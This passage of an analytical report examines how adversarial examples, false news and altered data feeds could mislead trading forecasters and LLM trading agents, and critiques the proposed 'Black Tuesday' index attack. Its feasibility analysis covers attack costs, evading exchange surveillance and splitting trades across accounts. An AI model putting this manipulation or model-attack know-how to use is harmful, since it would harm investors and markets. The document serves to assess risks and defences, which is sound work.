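Correlation between the target models raises the chance that an attack fools nearly all of them at once, but it does not change how many the attack fools on average. If ten firms each have a forecaster and an attack fools each one 20% of the time, it fools two of the ten on average, however similar the forecasters are.

If the ten models fail independently, the chance that one attack fools at least eight is about 0.008%, or one in 13,000. If all ten are identical, it is 20%, because the attack fools either all of them or none. For a case in between, suppose that the models all react alike in 40% of attacks and independently in the rest. The correlation between any two is then 0.4, the figure that Begin and colleagues found for different model families. The chance of fooling at least eight becomes

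0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 0.008% ≈ 8%,

about a thousand times higher than for independent models. (A standard statistical model that spreads the outcomes more smoothly, the beta-binomial, gives about 7%.)

This doesn't help an attacker who only wants to exploit one firm, but it greatly helps one who wants many firms to sell together. That attacker can try again after a failure, provided that failed attempts are cheap and nobody notices them. The example's weak point is the 0.4, which measures whether models get the same questions wrong. Nobody has measured the same quantity for attacks on the forecasters that trading firms use.

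### The case that firms' models differ

The law firm Sidley's *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Markets* (2024) argues that fears that firms all use similar models are probably overstated. It says that most financial institutions prefer simple models such as linear regression, and that those using neural networks choose different designs for different tasks. It also argues that even firms with the same design use different data and prepare them differently, and that funds have different goals and time horizons, so some will buy when others sell.

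The point about data is the strongest, because private inputs and different preprocessing make a surrogate fail. A fund that reads satellite images and holds shares for a year has little in common with a firm that forecasts the next ten seconds from the order book. None of the transfer tests on market data compared models that differed this much, so their results probably overstate how widely a perturbation would transfer among real firms' models.

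Sidley's other points are less convincing as protection against attack. Simple models are not necessarily diverse, since two firms that fit a linear regression to the same data will get the same weights. Different network designs gave little protection in the order-book and data-feed experiments. Although every sale needs a buyer, the buyer may appear only at a much lower price.

The assumption that target models differ from one another is harder to defend for LLM trading agents. Of the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena examined, 12 used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, 14 took news as input and all 15 took past prices. An attacker can rent the same kind of model and test a false report on it before publishing. The attacker still does not know the owner's instructions, and the tests with aggressive and conservative risk settings showed that these matter.

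For now, this similarity is mostly limited to academic designs and retail users. FMSB (2026), a standards body for wholesale markets, wrote in February that highly autonomous trading by generative AI did not yet exist in financial markets. Retail agents have spread since then, and Wang and Saxena observe that people who build them without writing code tend to rely on the same few free data sources. An attacker who offered another free source that seemed good could steer many of these agents at once without knowing anything about their models.

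## How much money, skill and concealment an attack needs

Knowing which change would mislead a model doesn't help an attacker much if they can't afford to make it or would go to prison for it.

An attacker may need to hold hundreds of times as much money as they lose. The ratio was even higher in the order-book attacks by Goldblum and colleagues, which required roughly $5,000 to $54,000 of capital and lost less than a dollar on average. Moving the price itself usually requires trading, which raises both the capital needed and the loss. But the attacker can sell the shares afterwards, and they keep most of their value. Altering a data feed or posting a false headline takes no trading capital, unless the attacker also wants to profit from the result.

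### The square-root rule

Large investors usually split a big order into many small ones and trade them over minutes, hours or days. On average, the whole order moves the price by

relative price change ≈ c × σ × √(Q / V).

Here σ is the stock's daily volatility, or the size of a typical daily price change. Q is the size of the whole order, V is the stock's total trading volume in a day, and c is a number close to 1. Because of the square root, an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. How fast the order is traded matters little. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) compares two orders of the same size, one making up 0.1% of market volume while it runs and the other 1%. Under the rule, both move the price by essentially the same amount.

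In the most thorough test, *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) used records of every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019, with codes that let them track each trader. They fitted the rule to 2,299 sets of stock data, letting the exponent vary rather than fixing it at 0.5. The average exponent was 0.489, the same as in simulated data that followed the square root exactly. The average value of c was 0.84.

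Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found the same square-root relationship in 178 days of trading in Apple shares. The value of c was 0.69, but the Nasdaq data are anonymous, so the method can lump together purchases by different traders. Vasaikar halves the figure to 0.34 to correct for this and thinks the true value lies between the two.

Some theories hold that a purchase moves the price because other traders suspect the buyer knows something. An attacker usually knows nothing special about the company, so on those theories other traders might learn to ignore the attacker's purchases. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) argues from Tokyo data that the effect is mechanical, in which case uninformed purchases move prices too.

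The rule has only been observed under fairly normal conditions. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) limits it to orders that trade neither too fast nor too slowly and make up a small share of the volume, and Bouchaud and colleagues put the usual range at up to about 10% of daily volume. Researchers also disagree about whether the rule applies to isolated orders, which an attacker might well place. A recent theory by Bonart derives the rule from the way markets adapt to investors who trade repeatedly. Bouchaud and colleagues point out that, on one reading of this theory, isolated orders should not follow the rule. Data from their investment firm, Capital Fund Management, suggest that isolated orders do follow it, but they intend to check again.

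### Moving a small stock and a large one

Solving the rule for the size of the order gives

Q / V = (price change / (c × σ))².

For a stock with a daily volatility of 2% and c = 1, a 0.5% move requires trading (0.5 / 2)² = 6.25% of the daily volume.

| Price move | Share of daily volume | Stock trading $5 million a day | Stock trading $10 billion a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.25% | $12,500 | $25 million |
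| 0.5% | 6.25% | $312,500 | $625 million |
| 1% | 25% | $1.25 million | $2.5 billion |

The bottom row is outside the range in which researchers have observed the rule, so it is only a rough guide. The other figures are probably too low. With the average c from Tokyo, the 0.5% move takes 8.8% of the daily volume. With the uncorrected figure for Apple, it takes 13%, or $1.3 billion in the larger stock. The corrected figure raises this to 54%, where the rule can't be trusted. The Apple orders were also much smaller than this. The largest group moved the price by an average of 5.6% of the daily volatility, which would be 0.11% for the stock in this example.

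How much of this money the attacker loses depends partly on how long the price rise lasts. If the price rises with the square root of the amount bought so far, the attacker's average purchase price is above the starting price by two-thirds of the final rise. In *Slow decay of impact in equity markets*, Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues (2019) studied more than 8 million orders by institutional investors in American shares. About two-thirds of the peak effect on price remained at the end of the day. Over roughly 50 days, the effect fell to about half its end-of-day level.

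An attacker who pushes a price up by 0.5% therefore pays about 0.33% above the starting price, and the shares are worth about that much at the end of the day. Selling them then pushes the price down by 0.33% on average over the sale. The expected loss before fees is about $1,000 in the small stock and $2.1 million in the large one. Waiting for the price effect to fade before selling raises the loss to about $1,600 and $3.1 million. The attacker needs capital of 200 to 300 times the expected loss. Luck matters more than either loss figure, since a stock with 2% daily volatility could easily gain or lose the attacker four times as much in a day.

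### Why trading can't make small, exact changes

According to the rule, a 0.02% move should be very cheap, at around $500 in the small stock. This is the size of change that misled the forecasting models in the data-feed experiments. But prices also move for other reasons. An American trading day has 390 minutes, and random price changes grow with the square root of time, so a stock that moves 2% in a day moves about

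2% / √390 ≈ 0.10%

in a minute. Ordinary noise is therefore five times as large as the change the attacker wants. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) makes the same point about large orders in general, whose effect tends to be small relative to volatility.

Suppose the attacker needs the price to be within 0.02% of a particular value at the end of each minute. If the noise is normally distributed and the attacker aims perfectly, the price will be close enough about 16% of the time, and for five minutes in a row about once in 10,000 attempts. The attacker could try to cancel the noise by trading against it, but by the square-root rule, offsetting a typical one-minute change takes 0.25% of the daily volume. The attacker would have to trade that much every minute, which is about as much as everyone else trades in an average minute.

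A universal perturbation is less demanding because it works on many price paths, so the attacker only has to add the right shift to whatever the price would have been. But the attacker can't see what the price would have been, so they can't check the shift, and the square-root rule predicts only its average size. In the Apple data, the price moved against the direction of the reconstructed order about one time in seven. The effects of a trade also linger, so a purchase meant to raise one minute's price also raises the next few. By contrast, someone who controls a data feed can set each minute's price separately and exactly.

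The data-feed experiments are therefore poor evidence that an attacker could mislead the same models by trading. The order-book attacks avoid much of this problem because the attacker chooses exactly how many shares to offer and doesn't need to move the traded price.

### Hiding from other traders and from the exchange

Other traders see only anonymous orders, so they find it hard to spot a patient buyer. Bouchaud and colleagues calculate how many trades it would take to detect one investor's steady buying with a statistical test. If the investor accounts for 10% of trades and conditions are favourable, about 100 trades are enough. If the share is 1% and other people's orders also come in long runs of buying or selling, it takes about a million. Bouchaud and colleagues have also looked repeatedly for signs that the market reacts to their own firm's orders, and found very little. They caution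 that traders can use other clues, such as the size and timing of orders.

Buying more slowly makes an attack less conspicuous, but it also makes the result less certain. If the attacker wants the 0.5% move within half an hour, their purchases would make up almost half of all trading in that time. If they spread the purchases over the whole day, they account for only about 6% of trading, but the day's ordinary price fluctuations are four times as large as the push, so the price may well end the day lower than it began.

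The exchange has a much better view, because it records which broker or account sent each order. Its surveillance software can search these records for suspicious patterns, and the regulator can ask for customers' names. Goldblum and colleagues suggest that computer-designed orders may be harder to detect than the cruder ones human spoofers place. They did not test this against a real surveillance system, and several recent cases relied on evidence that a cleverer choice of orders would not have hidden.

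The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) describes how alerts at the National Stock Exchange and at SEBI, India's markets regulator, flagged a small broker that was making unusually large profits on stock options while losing money on futures in the same stocks. (An option gives the right to trade at a set price, and a future is an agreement to trade at a later date.) SEBI alleges that the broker and a related firm used the futures trades to distort prices, mostly in smaller stocks, so that the options would pay off. It froze 281 million rupees of alleged gains, roughly $3 million.

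In another case, the clue was one firm's share of the orders. Prokerala's *SEBI flags alleged manipulation in first Closing Auction Session order* (2026) reports that the SENSEX, an index of large Indian companies, jumped by 362 points (about 0.5%) in about two seconds, ten days after India's exchanges introduced a closing auction in August 2026. Outlook Business reports that a single firm accounted for 99.91% of the value of buy orders during the jump. A second firm offered 1.265 million shares for sale and cancelled the entire order within seconds. SEBI puts the two firms' combined gains at about 37 million rupees (about $400,000). These are allegations in a preliminary order. If they are right, the case shows that a short auction can be far easier to move than the square-root rule suggests, and that an attacker who dominates it is easy to find.

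### How long detection takes

SEBI issued its order about the auction six days after the trading. In the options case, the alleged manipulation began in December 2025, the exchange questioned the broker in February and March, and the order came in September. The broker stopped trading for itself after the questioning, but the period under investigation runs until June, so the related firm apparently carried on. Mingran Wang, the Californian day trader, allegedly spoofed for about three years before the SEC acted. The longest of these delays was in SEBI's 2026 *Adjudication Order in respect of Raman Kumar & Sons (HUF)*, which deals with trades made in 2014 and 2015. Trades that the same two parties reversed with each other made up 81% of all trades in that market.

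A suspicious trading pattern does not prove intent. SEBI barred the American trading firm Jane Street from the Indian market in July 2025 over alleged manipulation. The firm argued that the exchange's own surveillance reports had cleared it (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). In October it was still contesting the case before a tribunal (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). A firm that trades large amounts every day can give an ordinary business reason for almost any single trade, but someone who opened an account last week cannot.

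These cases were all detected, so they don't show how many manipulators escape. They do suggest that surveillance works mainly by deterring people, because even six days is too late to prevent a crash that takes minutes. An attacker who needs to succeed only once and does not fear the consequences loses little when investigators later work out what happened.

### Spreading trades over many accounts

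Hofweber and colleagues argue that detection would be difficult because a group could divide the trades among its members. Dividing the trades does make each account look more ordinary. An alert that compares profits and losses within a single account would also miss a scheme that puts the losses in one account and the profits in another.

Splitting the trades among several accounts does not make the attack cheaper. Exchange trading is anonymous, so ten accounts that each buy a tenth of the shares should move the price about as far as one account that buys them all. The attackers need the same capital, and also have to open, fund and control ten accounts. Each account has to pass a broker's identity checks, and each extra person could talk to investigators. Shared addresses, money transfers and matching trades can also link the accounts. Outlook Money's *Sebi Bans 39 Entities In RRP Semiconductor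 Case* describes an order against 39 connected people and companies over alleged manipulation of a single stock. The group was caught despite its size, although the case doesn't show how long it went unnoticed.

AI agents might reduce the work of running many accounts. The Atlantic Council opinion article *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems* warns of agents that create false identities in bulk and coordinate thousands of transactions, but it gives no example of anyone doing this to move a stock price. Thousands of accounts making coordinated trades would also give surveillance software more suspicious activity to detect.

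### What the attacker has to be able to do

The order-book attack is the most technically demanding one published. Goldblum and colleagues had to write their own market simulator and make it fast enough to run thousands of times. But the data were available from a company that supplies Nasdaq order books for academic use, and the paper describes the method in enough detail for a good machine learning engineer to rebuild it. Other attacks took less skill. The attack on N-HiTS was an undergraduate project, and anyone could have written the false reports that misled LLM agents.

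The researchers also didn't have to break into a broker, get a false report into a real agent's news feed, or place orders on a live exchange within hundredths of a second. Hofweber and colleagues expect that attacking a whole index would take further research, a well-trained team and possibly a great deal of money.

AI probably reduces the skill needed for much of this work, although direct evidence from attacks on markets is scarce. In the AutoRedTrader experiment, a program wrote misinformation and improved it using feedback, without a person composing each item. But fluent text doesn't provide a channel that readers trust, which was a bigger obstacle for the Emulex and AP hoaxers than the writing. AI also makes it easier to produce convincing pictures, such as the fake one of an explosion at the Pentagon, and many versions of a story that seem to confirm each other.

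A drop in the required skill would matter most for intrusion, which can give attackers access to trusted news accounts and data feeds. The Atlantic Council article reports that in June Britain's top banking regulator voiced growing concern about major weaknesses that AI had exposed in banks' computer systems. Banks can use the same tools to find and repair those weaknesses, so the effect on attackers depends partly on whether banks repair them before attackers exploit them. The article also cites an FBI figure of $893 million in losses from schemes that used AI, which the FBI considers an underestimate. That total is not specific to market manipulation, and it doesn't show how many of the criminals would have failed without AI.

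AI may change how much skill an attack needs, but it does not reduce the capital needed to move a price or the noise that hides a small change. It should therefore help attackers who rely on false news or altered data more than those who rely on trading.

### When an attack pays

An attacker can profit from a falling price by selling shares short and buying them back for less. If the attacker shorts enough of the small stock to push its price down by 0.5%, that push alone earns nothing, because buying the shares back pushes the price up again. By the earlier arithmetic, selling and buying back costs 0.33% to 0.5% of the amount traded, plus fees. The attack is profitable only if misled models also sell and lower the price by more than this total cost before the attacker buys back.

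If the models' selling lowers the price by another 2%, the attacker makes about $5,000 on a position of $312,500. The same percentages would yield about $10 million in the large stock, but its price is harder for the misled models to move. Hofweber and colleagues accept that it is hard to predict whether such an attack on one stock would be profitable.

An attacker who spreads false news can move the price without trading, so even a small short position can make money if the attacker buys back before the truth comes out. The Emulex hoaxer profited this way. But profit makes the attacker easier to catch, because the money has to arrive in an account that somebody controls.

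Some attackers don't need a profit. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that a company might accept a loss to weaken a competitor whose share price matters to it. A state that wants to damage another country's economy can also accept a loss, and the state attacker in their index scenario expects to lose money. Most governments could easily afford to lose $2 million or $3 million to move one of the most heavily traded stocks by 0.5%. It would be harder to place $625 million with brokers without revealing whose money it is. An attacker who only loses money would also avoid alerts for suspicious profits, though not alerts for sudden price jumps or dominant buyers.

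States differ in what they want. According to the Atlantic Council article, hackers linked to North Korea stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. That is over three times the capital in the large-stock example, but the country uses such money to fund its weapons programmes and would presumably rather keep it. A state that owns many of the target country's shares and bonds would share the losses from an attack. The article also says that several Western financial institutions detected trading events in March 2025 that suggested someone had poisoned their models' data. This is weak evidence, because the article names no institution or source and says the details are confidential.

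Attackers differ even more in their fear of punishment than in their capital. Individuals can go to prison, and Appel (2026) reports in *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison* that one founder faces that sentence for spoofing. Criminal groups abroad are harder to arrest, but courts can seize any assets within their reach. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney Announces Recovery Of $19.5 Million For Victims* (2026) describes court action to seize cash and shares from China-based "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which manipulators drive up a stock's price and sell it to the people they have misled. Courts can do little to a foreign government, which has more to fear from sanctions, frozen assets and retaliation.

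The entries for capital and fear of punishment in this table are rough judgements based on these cases and the worked example.

| Attacker | Motive | Likely access | Capital | Fear of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Profit, sometimes a prank | A brokerage account and public posts; more for an insider | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars, enough to move only thinly traded stocks | High, if investigators can identify them |
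| Criminal group | Profit | Many accounts, false news, sometimes hacked systems | Up to millions of dollars | Moderate; lower abroad, though courts can seize assets |
| Rival firm | Trading profit, or harm to a competitor | Fast exchange connections, good data and its own models | Millions to billions of dollars | High, because it can lose its licence, customers and reputation |
| State | Economic damage or political pressure, sometimes money | Any of these, including intrusion and front companies | Billions of dollars | Low from courts; higher from sanctions and retaliation |

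## The proposed attack on a whole stock index, tested step by step

*The Black Tuesday Attack*, named after the 1929 crash, makes the most explicit published case that adversarial examples could damage a national economy. Hofweber and colleagues imagine an attacker who trades a small group of stocks until their prices form an adversarial example. Given those prices, forecasting models at many firms predict a steep fall in an index such as the Nasdaq. The firms then sell, causing the fall that the models predicted.

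The paper is an outline and reports no experiment, simulation or cost estimate. It combines earlier results, many from image recognition, on separate steps of the attack.

One of these results, from 2016, was a physical adversarial example. Researchers put coloured patterns on glasses frames, and a face recognition system then identified a male researcher wearing them as the actress Milla Jovovich. The glasses changed the scene in front of the camera instead of the digital picture, and they covered only a small part of the face. In the proposed attack, the stocks that the attacker can afford to move correspond to the glasses, and the attacker can't control any other prices.

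The comparison fails in two ways. Unlike the fixed pattern on the glasses, prices keep changing as other people trade. A wrong forecast can also come true if enough people act on it, whereas a wrong identification doesn't change the face.

### The paper's threat model

Hofweber and colleagues set out their assumptions in a table. The version below adds what each entry leaves open.

| Field | What the paper states | What it leaves open |
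|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A state, large company or other organisation with ample resources | The budget |
| Goal | Destabilise the market by making models confidently predict a sell-off | How long the disruption must last |
| Target | Forecasting models that financial institutions use in their decisions | Which institutions, and how far ahead the models forecast |
| Method | Design small price changes on a surrogate, produce them by trading, and adjust as the market moves | How many stocks, and how large the changes |
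| Knowledge | Public market data and nothing about the target models | Whether public data are enough |
| Access | Market prices, which the target models take in | How precisely trading can set them |
| Constraints | Limited capital and the target models' resistance to attack | Price noise, other traders' reactions and detection |
| Success | Some market participants switch to selling, and the index falls by a certain percentage within a short time | How many participants, and what percentage |

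This attacker has only public information and can only trade, but wants a larger effect than any attacker considered so far. In the experiments with the highest success rates against numerical forecasters, the attacker had much more access, such as control of the data feed.

Neither success measure requires harm to the economy. The 2013 AP hoax cut the S&P 500 by about 0.9% for a few minutes, and a fall like that could meet both measures. Hofweber and colleagues accept that they can't predict whether the attack would cause a brief dip or a recession.

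For the attack to work, five things have to be true:

1. Changing the prices of a few stocks makes the attacker's surrogate predict a steep fall in the index.
2. The attacker can produce those prices by trading.
3. The same prices mislead the models that firms use.
4. Enough firms sell as a result.
5. The first fall leads to further selling.

### Changing an index forecast through a few stocks

The closest test of the first step is in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* by Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one behind AutoRedTrader. They had already suggested that someone could mislead the forecast for one stock by investing in others, though their experiments did not use stocks. In one experiment, a neural network forecast the electricity use of ten customers together, and the attacker tried to distort the forecast for one customer without changing that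 customer's own history. Changing the history of one other customer raised the average forecasting error by 20%, and changing the histories of five raised it by 102%. A second version of the attack, which chose the customers and the changes partly at random, raised the error by more than 200% with five customers.

These results show that a forecast can be vulnerable through other series, but the changes allowed were very large. The attacker could alter any past value by up to half the largest value in the history, or up to $50 a share for a stock that had peaked at $100. The attack was also less reliable on road traffic data, where the first version slightly lowered the error when it altered one or three series. Liu and colleagues measured the size of the error regardless of its direction, while the Black Tuesday attacker needs a confident forecast of a fall.

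Other experiments did steer the direction of forecasts. Zhang and colleagues could make downloadable time-series models forecast a chosen path, and they found it easier to change the overall trend than one part of the forecast. Larger changes to the input helped only up to a point, after which they could push the forecast past the target. They used no market data. Luszczynski used share prices, and one version of his attack turned an average forecast rise of 2.2 cents a day into a fall of half a cent a day, which is far from a crash. The attack needed changes of up to 2% in the stock's own prices.

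Restricting the attack to a few stocks also means moving each one further, as the linear forecaster with 300 inputs illustrates. Suppose each input is the latest price change of a different stock. Moving all 300 by 0.001 lowers the score by 0.12. An attacker who can move only ten must move each by 0.03, or 30 times as far, for the same effect. Under the square-root rule, that takes 900 times as much trading in each stock, and 30 times as much in total if all the stocks normally trade in equal volume. The restriction therefore saves money only if the chosen stocks are much cheaper to move than the others, or matter much more to the forecast.

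The two requirements may conflict, because the Nasdaq gives the most weight to large companies, whose share prices cost the most to move. Hofweber and colleagues reply that small companies might still be highly relevant to a forecast of the index. That is possible, but nobody seems to have measured how much index forecasters depend on small stocks.

### Producing the prices by trading

Hofweber and colleagues think producing the required prices should be feasible, citing the simulator that Goldblum and colleagues built. But Goldblum and colleagues' attack only had to change an average of unfilled orders. Moving traded prices is harder, because ordinary noise over one minute is about five times as large as a 0.02% push.

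Pushing several stocks at once makes the attack stronger relative to the noise. If the attacker pushes 25 equally important stocks in the right directions, the effects on the forecast add up, while independent noise in the 25 prices partly cancels. The combined push would then be about as large as the combined noise. In practice the noise would be larger, because stocks tend to rise and fall together, which reduces the cancellation, and because the stocks the attacker leaves alone add noise too.

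Hofweber and colleagues' main answer to imprecise prices is that the attacker can adapt. In their example, the attacker plans to adjust ten stocks over ten steps, but after five steps another stock moves so far that the plan no longer works. The attacker then calculates new changes for the remaining steps. They expect recalculating to work better than a universal perturbation like the one Nehemya and colleagues used, because many different sets of prices would mislead the same model. It also helps that time-series models are sensitive to the latest values. But each new plan has to start from prices that are already fixed, and Hofweber and colleagues say that nobody has properly studied the approach.

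Their other answer is that the attacker could try again. They also suggest that the attack would be easier when trading is quiet. Quiet trading makes prices cheaper to move, but it may also mean that fewer of the targeted firms are active.

The alleged manipulation of India's closing auction is some evidence that trading can move a whole index. But the alleged scheme was simply a surge of buying, and it didn't require any individual stock to reach a particular price.

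### Carrying the error over to other firms' models

Hofweber and colleagues expect the perturbation to transfer because firms probably train their models on much the same public data. They say researchers have shown transfer between time-series models, but the studies they cite for this are about images. A test by Nehemya and colleagues, which they cite elsewhere, provides better support, although the models in it were closely matched.

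Liu and colleagues found that perturbations transferred much less well between models with different inputs. They built a perturbation on a model that forecasts one electricity customer at a time, then gave it to a model that forecasts ten together. The error for the target customer rose by 12%, compared with 35% for a perturbation built on the ten-customer model itself. An attacker who doesn't know whether a firm forecasts the index from its own history, from 50 stocks or from 3,000 faces a similar problem. Zeng and colleagues also list generalisation across models as an open question in their review of attacks on financial time series.

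The objection that firms' models differ is therefore strong, and repeating the attack doesn't fully answer it. Trying again helps if the perturbation failed because of an unlucky price movement, but much less if the firms' models use inputs that the surrogate lacks.

### Getting enough firms to sell

The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* reports an estimate that accounts using AI carry out over 60% of American stock transactions. The attack would have plenty of sellers if all these accounts traded on similar index forecasts, but an account can use AI to split up large orders or choose individual stocks without forecasting any index. The surveys of Dutch and other European firms don't show how much money is traded on index forecasts either. A firm that forecasts the next ten seconds may also hold few shares to sell, although it could sell short.

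Forecasts of market prices are also weak, so a sensible firm gives each one little weight. Suppose a model explains 1% of the daily variation in an index that typically moves 1% a day. If the model's forecasts are well calibrated, their typical size is

√0.01 × 1% = 0.1%.

A forecast of a 5% fall would be 50 times the usual size. Many firms would treat it as a data error, or would already limit how much they trade on one signal. The attacker could aim for a normal-looking forecast, such as a 0.2% fall, but firms would then sell less.

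Hofweber and colleagues describe financial forecasts as reasonably good and don't address this objection directly. They do argue that an initial fall would make the forecast look correct and justify more selling. That could persuade firms that hesitated at first, but only after other firms had sold enough to cause the initial fall.

### Whether the fall would feed on itself

If an attack pushes prices below what the shares are worth, other traders have a reason to buy, which would push prices back up. Hofweber and colleagues expect this correction if people realise what caused the fall, but they give three reasons why people might not. First, the forecasts come true, so the models appear to have worked. Second, each manipulated price changes only slightly, and different traders can make the changes. Third, hardly anyone knows such an attack is possible.

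The argument has some force. The AP and Emulex hoaxes lost their effect once someone denied the false story, but real prices contain no statement to deny. Investors who see an unexplained fall may also wait, in case others know something they don't.

But a pension fund that values companies by their profits can buy without recognising an adversarial example, because shares have become cheaper while profits haven't changed. The more the attack depends on automatic selling without bad news, the more attractive the prices become to such investors. It is uncertain whether they would buy quickly enough. In a simulated market, Wang and Saxena found that LLM agents that sell when prices fall can greatly deepen a crash, but their test didn't include adversarial prices.

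A forecast that comes true for an hour may also stop being true, because the selling that lowered the index gives investors no lasting reason to value the companies less. The fall would damage the economy only if it had some other effect, such as bankrupting firms that had borrowed to buy shares.

### How the probabilities combine

Each step may look plausible alone, and the whole attack can still be unlikely. If each of the five steps has a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five do is

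0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%.

If each of the five steps has a 90% probability, the combined probability is 59%. Nobody has estimated the real probabilities, so these figures show only how much the conclusion depends on the values assumed. Lasting damage to the economy would be a sixth step, and at 50% it would halve the first result to about 1.6%.

Hofweber and colleagues point out that the attack doesn't need to be certain to be dangerous, because the attacker can keep trying. With a 3.1% chance each time, 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

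1 − (1 − 0.031)²⁰ ≈ 47%.

But the attempts aren't independent. If firms' models don't share the surrogate's weaknesses, every attempt will fail for that reason. The next table keeps every step at 50% but treats some steps as lasting facts about the market, which are either true for all 20 attempts or false for all of them.

| Steps that depend on luck in each attempt | One attempt | At least one success in 20 |
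|---|---|---|
| All five | 3.1% | 47% |
| Producing the prices, and the fall feeding on itself | 3.1% | 12.5% |
| Producing the prices only | 3.1% | 6.3% |

The last two rows seem closer to the truth, because vulnerable surrogates, transfer and firms' trading rules probably change slowly. They do change over months as firms retrain their models, so a patient attacker would do somewhat better than the table suggests. In the bottom row, repetition only doubles the chance of success. Even a 6% chance would be alarming for an event on the scale of 1929, so the low probability is no reason to dismiss the proposal, but repeated attempts can't make up for a step that doesn't work.

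Repeated attempts are also more likely to be discovered. If each attempt had a 10% chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one of 20 would be discovered is 88%. Hofweber and colleagues think there is little risk in trying besides the cost. A state may not care about prosecution, but regulators who had discovered one attempt would know what to look for in the next.

Since Hofweber and colleagues released their proposal in October 2025, nobody appears to have published a test of the whole attack or a detailed reply. Much of the newer research on trading agents is about false text instead. Wang and Saxena, for instance, explicitly exclude spoofing and similar order-based attacks from their study of fake news. Researchers could test the first and third steps using only historical prices, and a clear failure in those tests would considerably weaken the case that the attack could work.

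### The version aimed at a single stock

Hofweber and colleagues also describe a smaller attack that makes models predict a fall in one company's shares. The attacker trains a surrogate model to forecast that stock and trades the few stocks the perturbation requires. The misled firms then sell the target company's shares. Hofweber and colleagues expect this version to be easier and more likely, because it has to mislead only one stock's forecast and because short sellers and rival companies might have reasons to attempt it.

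An attack on a single stock needs less to go right, because a fall in one stock requires fewer sellers than a fall in an index and the attacker doesn't have to set off selling across the whole market. The experiments by Nehemya and colleagues and by Luszczynski are also closer to this version because they used forecasts for individual stocks, although their attackers altered the data directly.

However, the attacker faces a tradeoff in choosing a target. Many models forecast the share price of a large company such as Apple, but firms with misled models would have to sell a huge number of shares to move it. A small company's price moves more easily, but fewer firms forecast it. Other traders can also correct the price of a single stock more safely than that of an index. If one bank's shares fall while those of similar banks don't, a trader can buy that bank's shares and short the others, and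 profit if its price recovers, with little exposure to the rest of the market. A trader can't hedge as well when correcting an index, because the market as a whole has no equally close substitute.

If the attacker mostly trades the target company's own shares, the attack begins to resemble ordinary manipulation. An adversarial example then helps only if the misled models' selling moves the price further than the attacker could have moved it with the same money.

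A company can do little to protect itself, because the models that forecast its share price belong to investment firms. Those firms pay for any defence, but part of the benefit goes to the companies whose shares they trade. The investment firms may therefore have too little reason to invest in defences, even ones that work.

### Doubts about the defences

Hofweber and colleagues consider three defences and find none reassuring. One is adversarial training, or retraining a model on adversarial examples. They worry that training on invented prices would make ordinary forecasts worse, and that few firms would accept worse forecasts to prevent an attack that will probably never happen. A model trained against simple attacks may also remain vulnerable to more sophisticated ones.

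Smoothing slightly alters the actual prices before the model makes its forecast, to try to destroy the attacker's pattern. Liu and colleagues tested a version that adds random noise to the data many times and averages the resulting forecasts. Hofweber and colleagues again expect worse forecasts, because smoothing can remove useful information in small price changes.

Liu and colleagues report more encouraging results for accuracy on unaltered data. Smoothing and their form of adversarial training each lowered the error on three of the four datasets, which covered electricity, traffic, taxi rides and Wikipedia visits. Protection against attack was uneven. When the attacker altered five series, adversarial training cut the error by 39% on the traffic data but by only 9% on the electricity data.

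Those series have strong daily or weekly patterns that survive some added noise, whereas the patterns in share prices are faint. The doubts about adversarial training seem justified for trading firms, because the retraining that Nehemya and colleagues tested on market data removed about half of their models' advantage over chance. The effect of smoothing on share price forecasts remains unclear.

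The third defence is to detect the manipulation itself. Hofweber and colleagues expect this to be difficult but accept that a series of trades aimed at an exact price might leave a recognisable pattern. Their scenario makes such a pattern more likely, because an attacker who keeps correcting ten prices has to trade against every unwanted movement.

A firm can also limit the damage without recognising the attack, by capping how much it sells on any one model's forecast or requiring a person to approve unusually large sales. Both measures make the fourth step harder, though they don't make the model more accurate or robust. They also mean the firm will sometimes sell too slowly when a model correctly forecasts a fall.

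## How fooled models could cause a market-wide fall

The last step of the index attack doesn't depend on how the attacker fooled the models. A false headline that makes enough models sell would work as well as an adversarial example, if their selling makes other traders sell too.

### How selling leads to more selling

A large sale lowers the price, and some traders respond to a lower price by selling. Trend-following programs expect the fall to continue. A stop-loss order sells automatically once the price drops to a set level. Investors who bought with borrowed money may have to sell to repay the lender. Suppose that every 1% fall triggers sales that lower the price by another *r* × 1%. An initial fall of 1% then grows to

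1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r) per cent.

With *r* = 0.5 the fall doubles, and with *r* = 0.9 it becomes ten times as large. If *r* reaches 1, the price keeps falling until something changes.

Value buyers, who buy shares priced well below their estimate of what the company is worth, reduce *r*. So do market makers, who absorb brief imbalances between buyers and sellers. But value buyers need time and money, and market makers tend to offer to buy fewer shares when prices move quickly, so *r* can rise when a low value matters most. A trading pause, which an exchange or broker applies automatically after a sharp move, delays automatic selling while buyers decide whether the new price is attractive.

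### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices were already falling that day. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, told the Senate that investors were worried about Greece's finances and the British election, among other things. According to the regulators' report, summarized in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), the main indices were more than 4% below the previous day's close that afternoon when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points at its worst and ended the day down 348.

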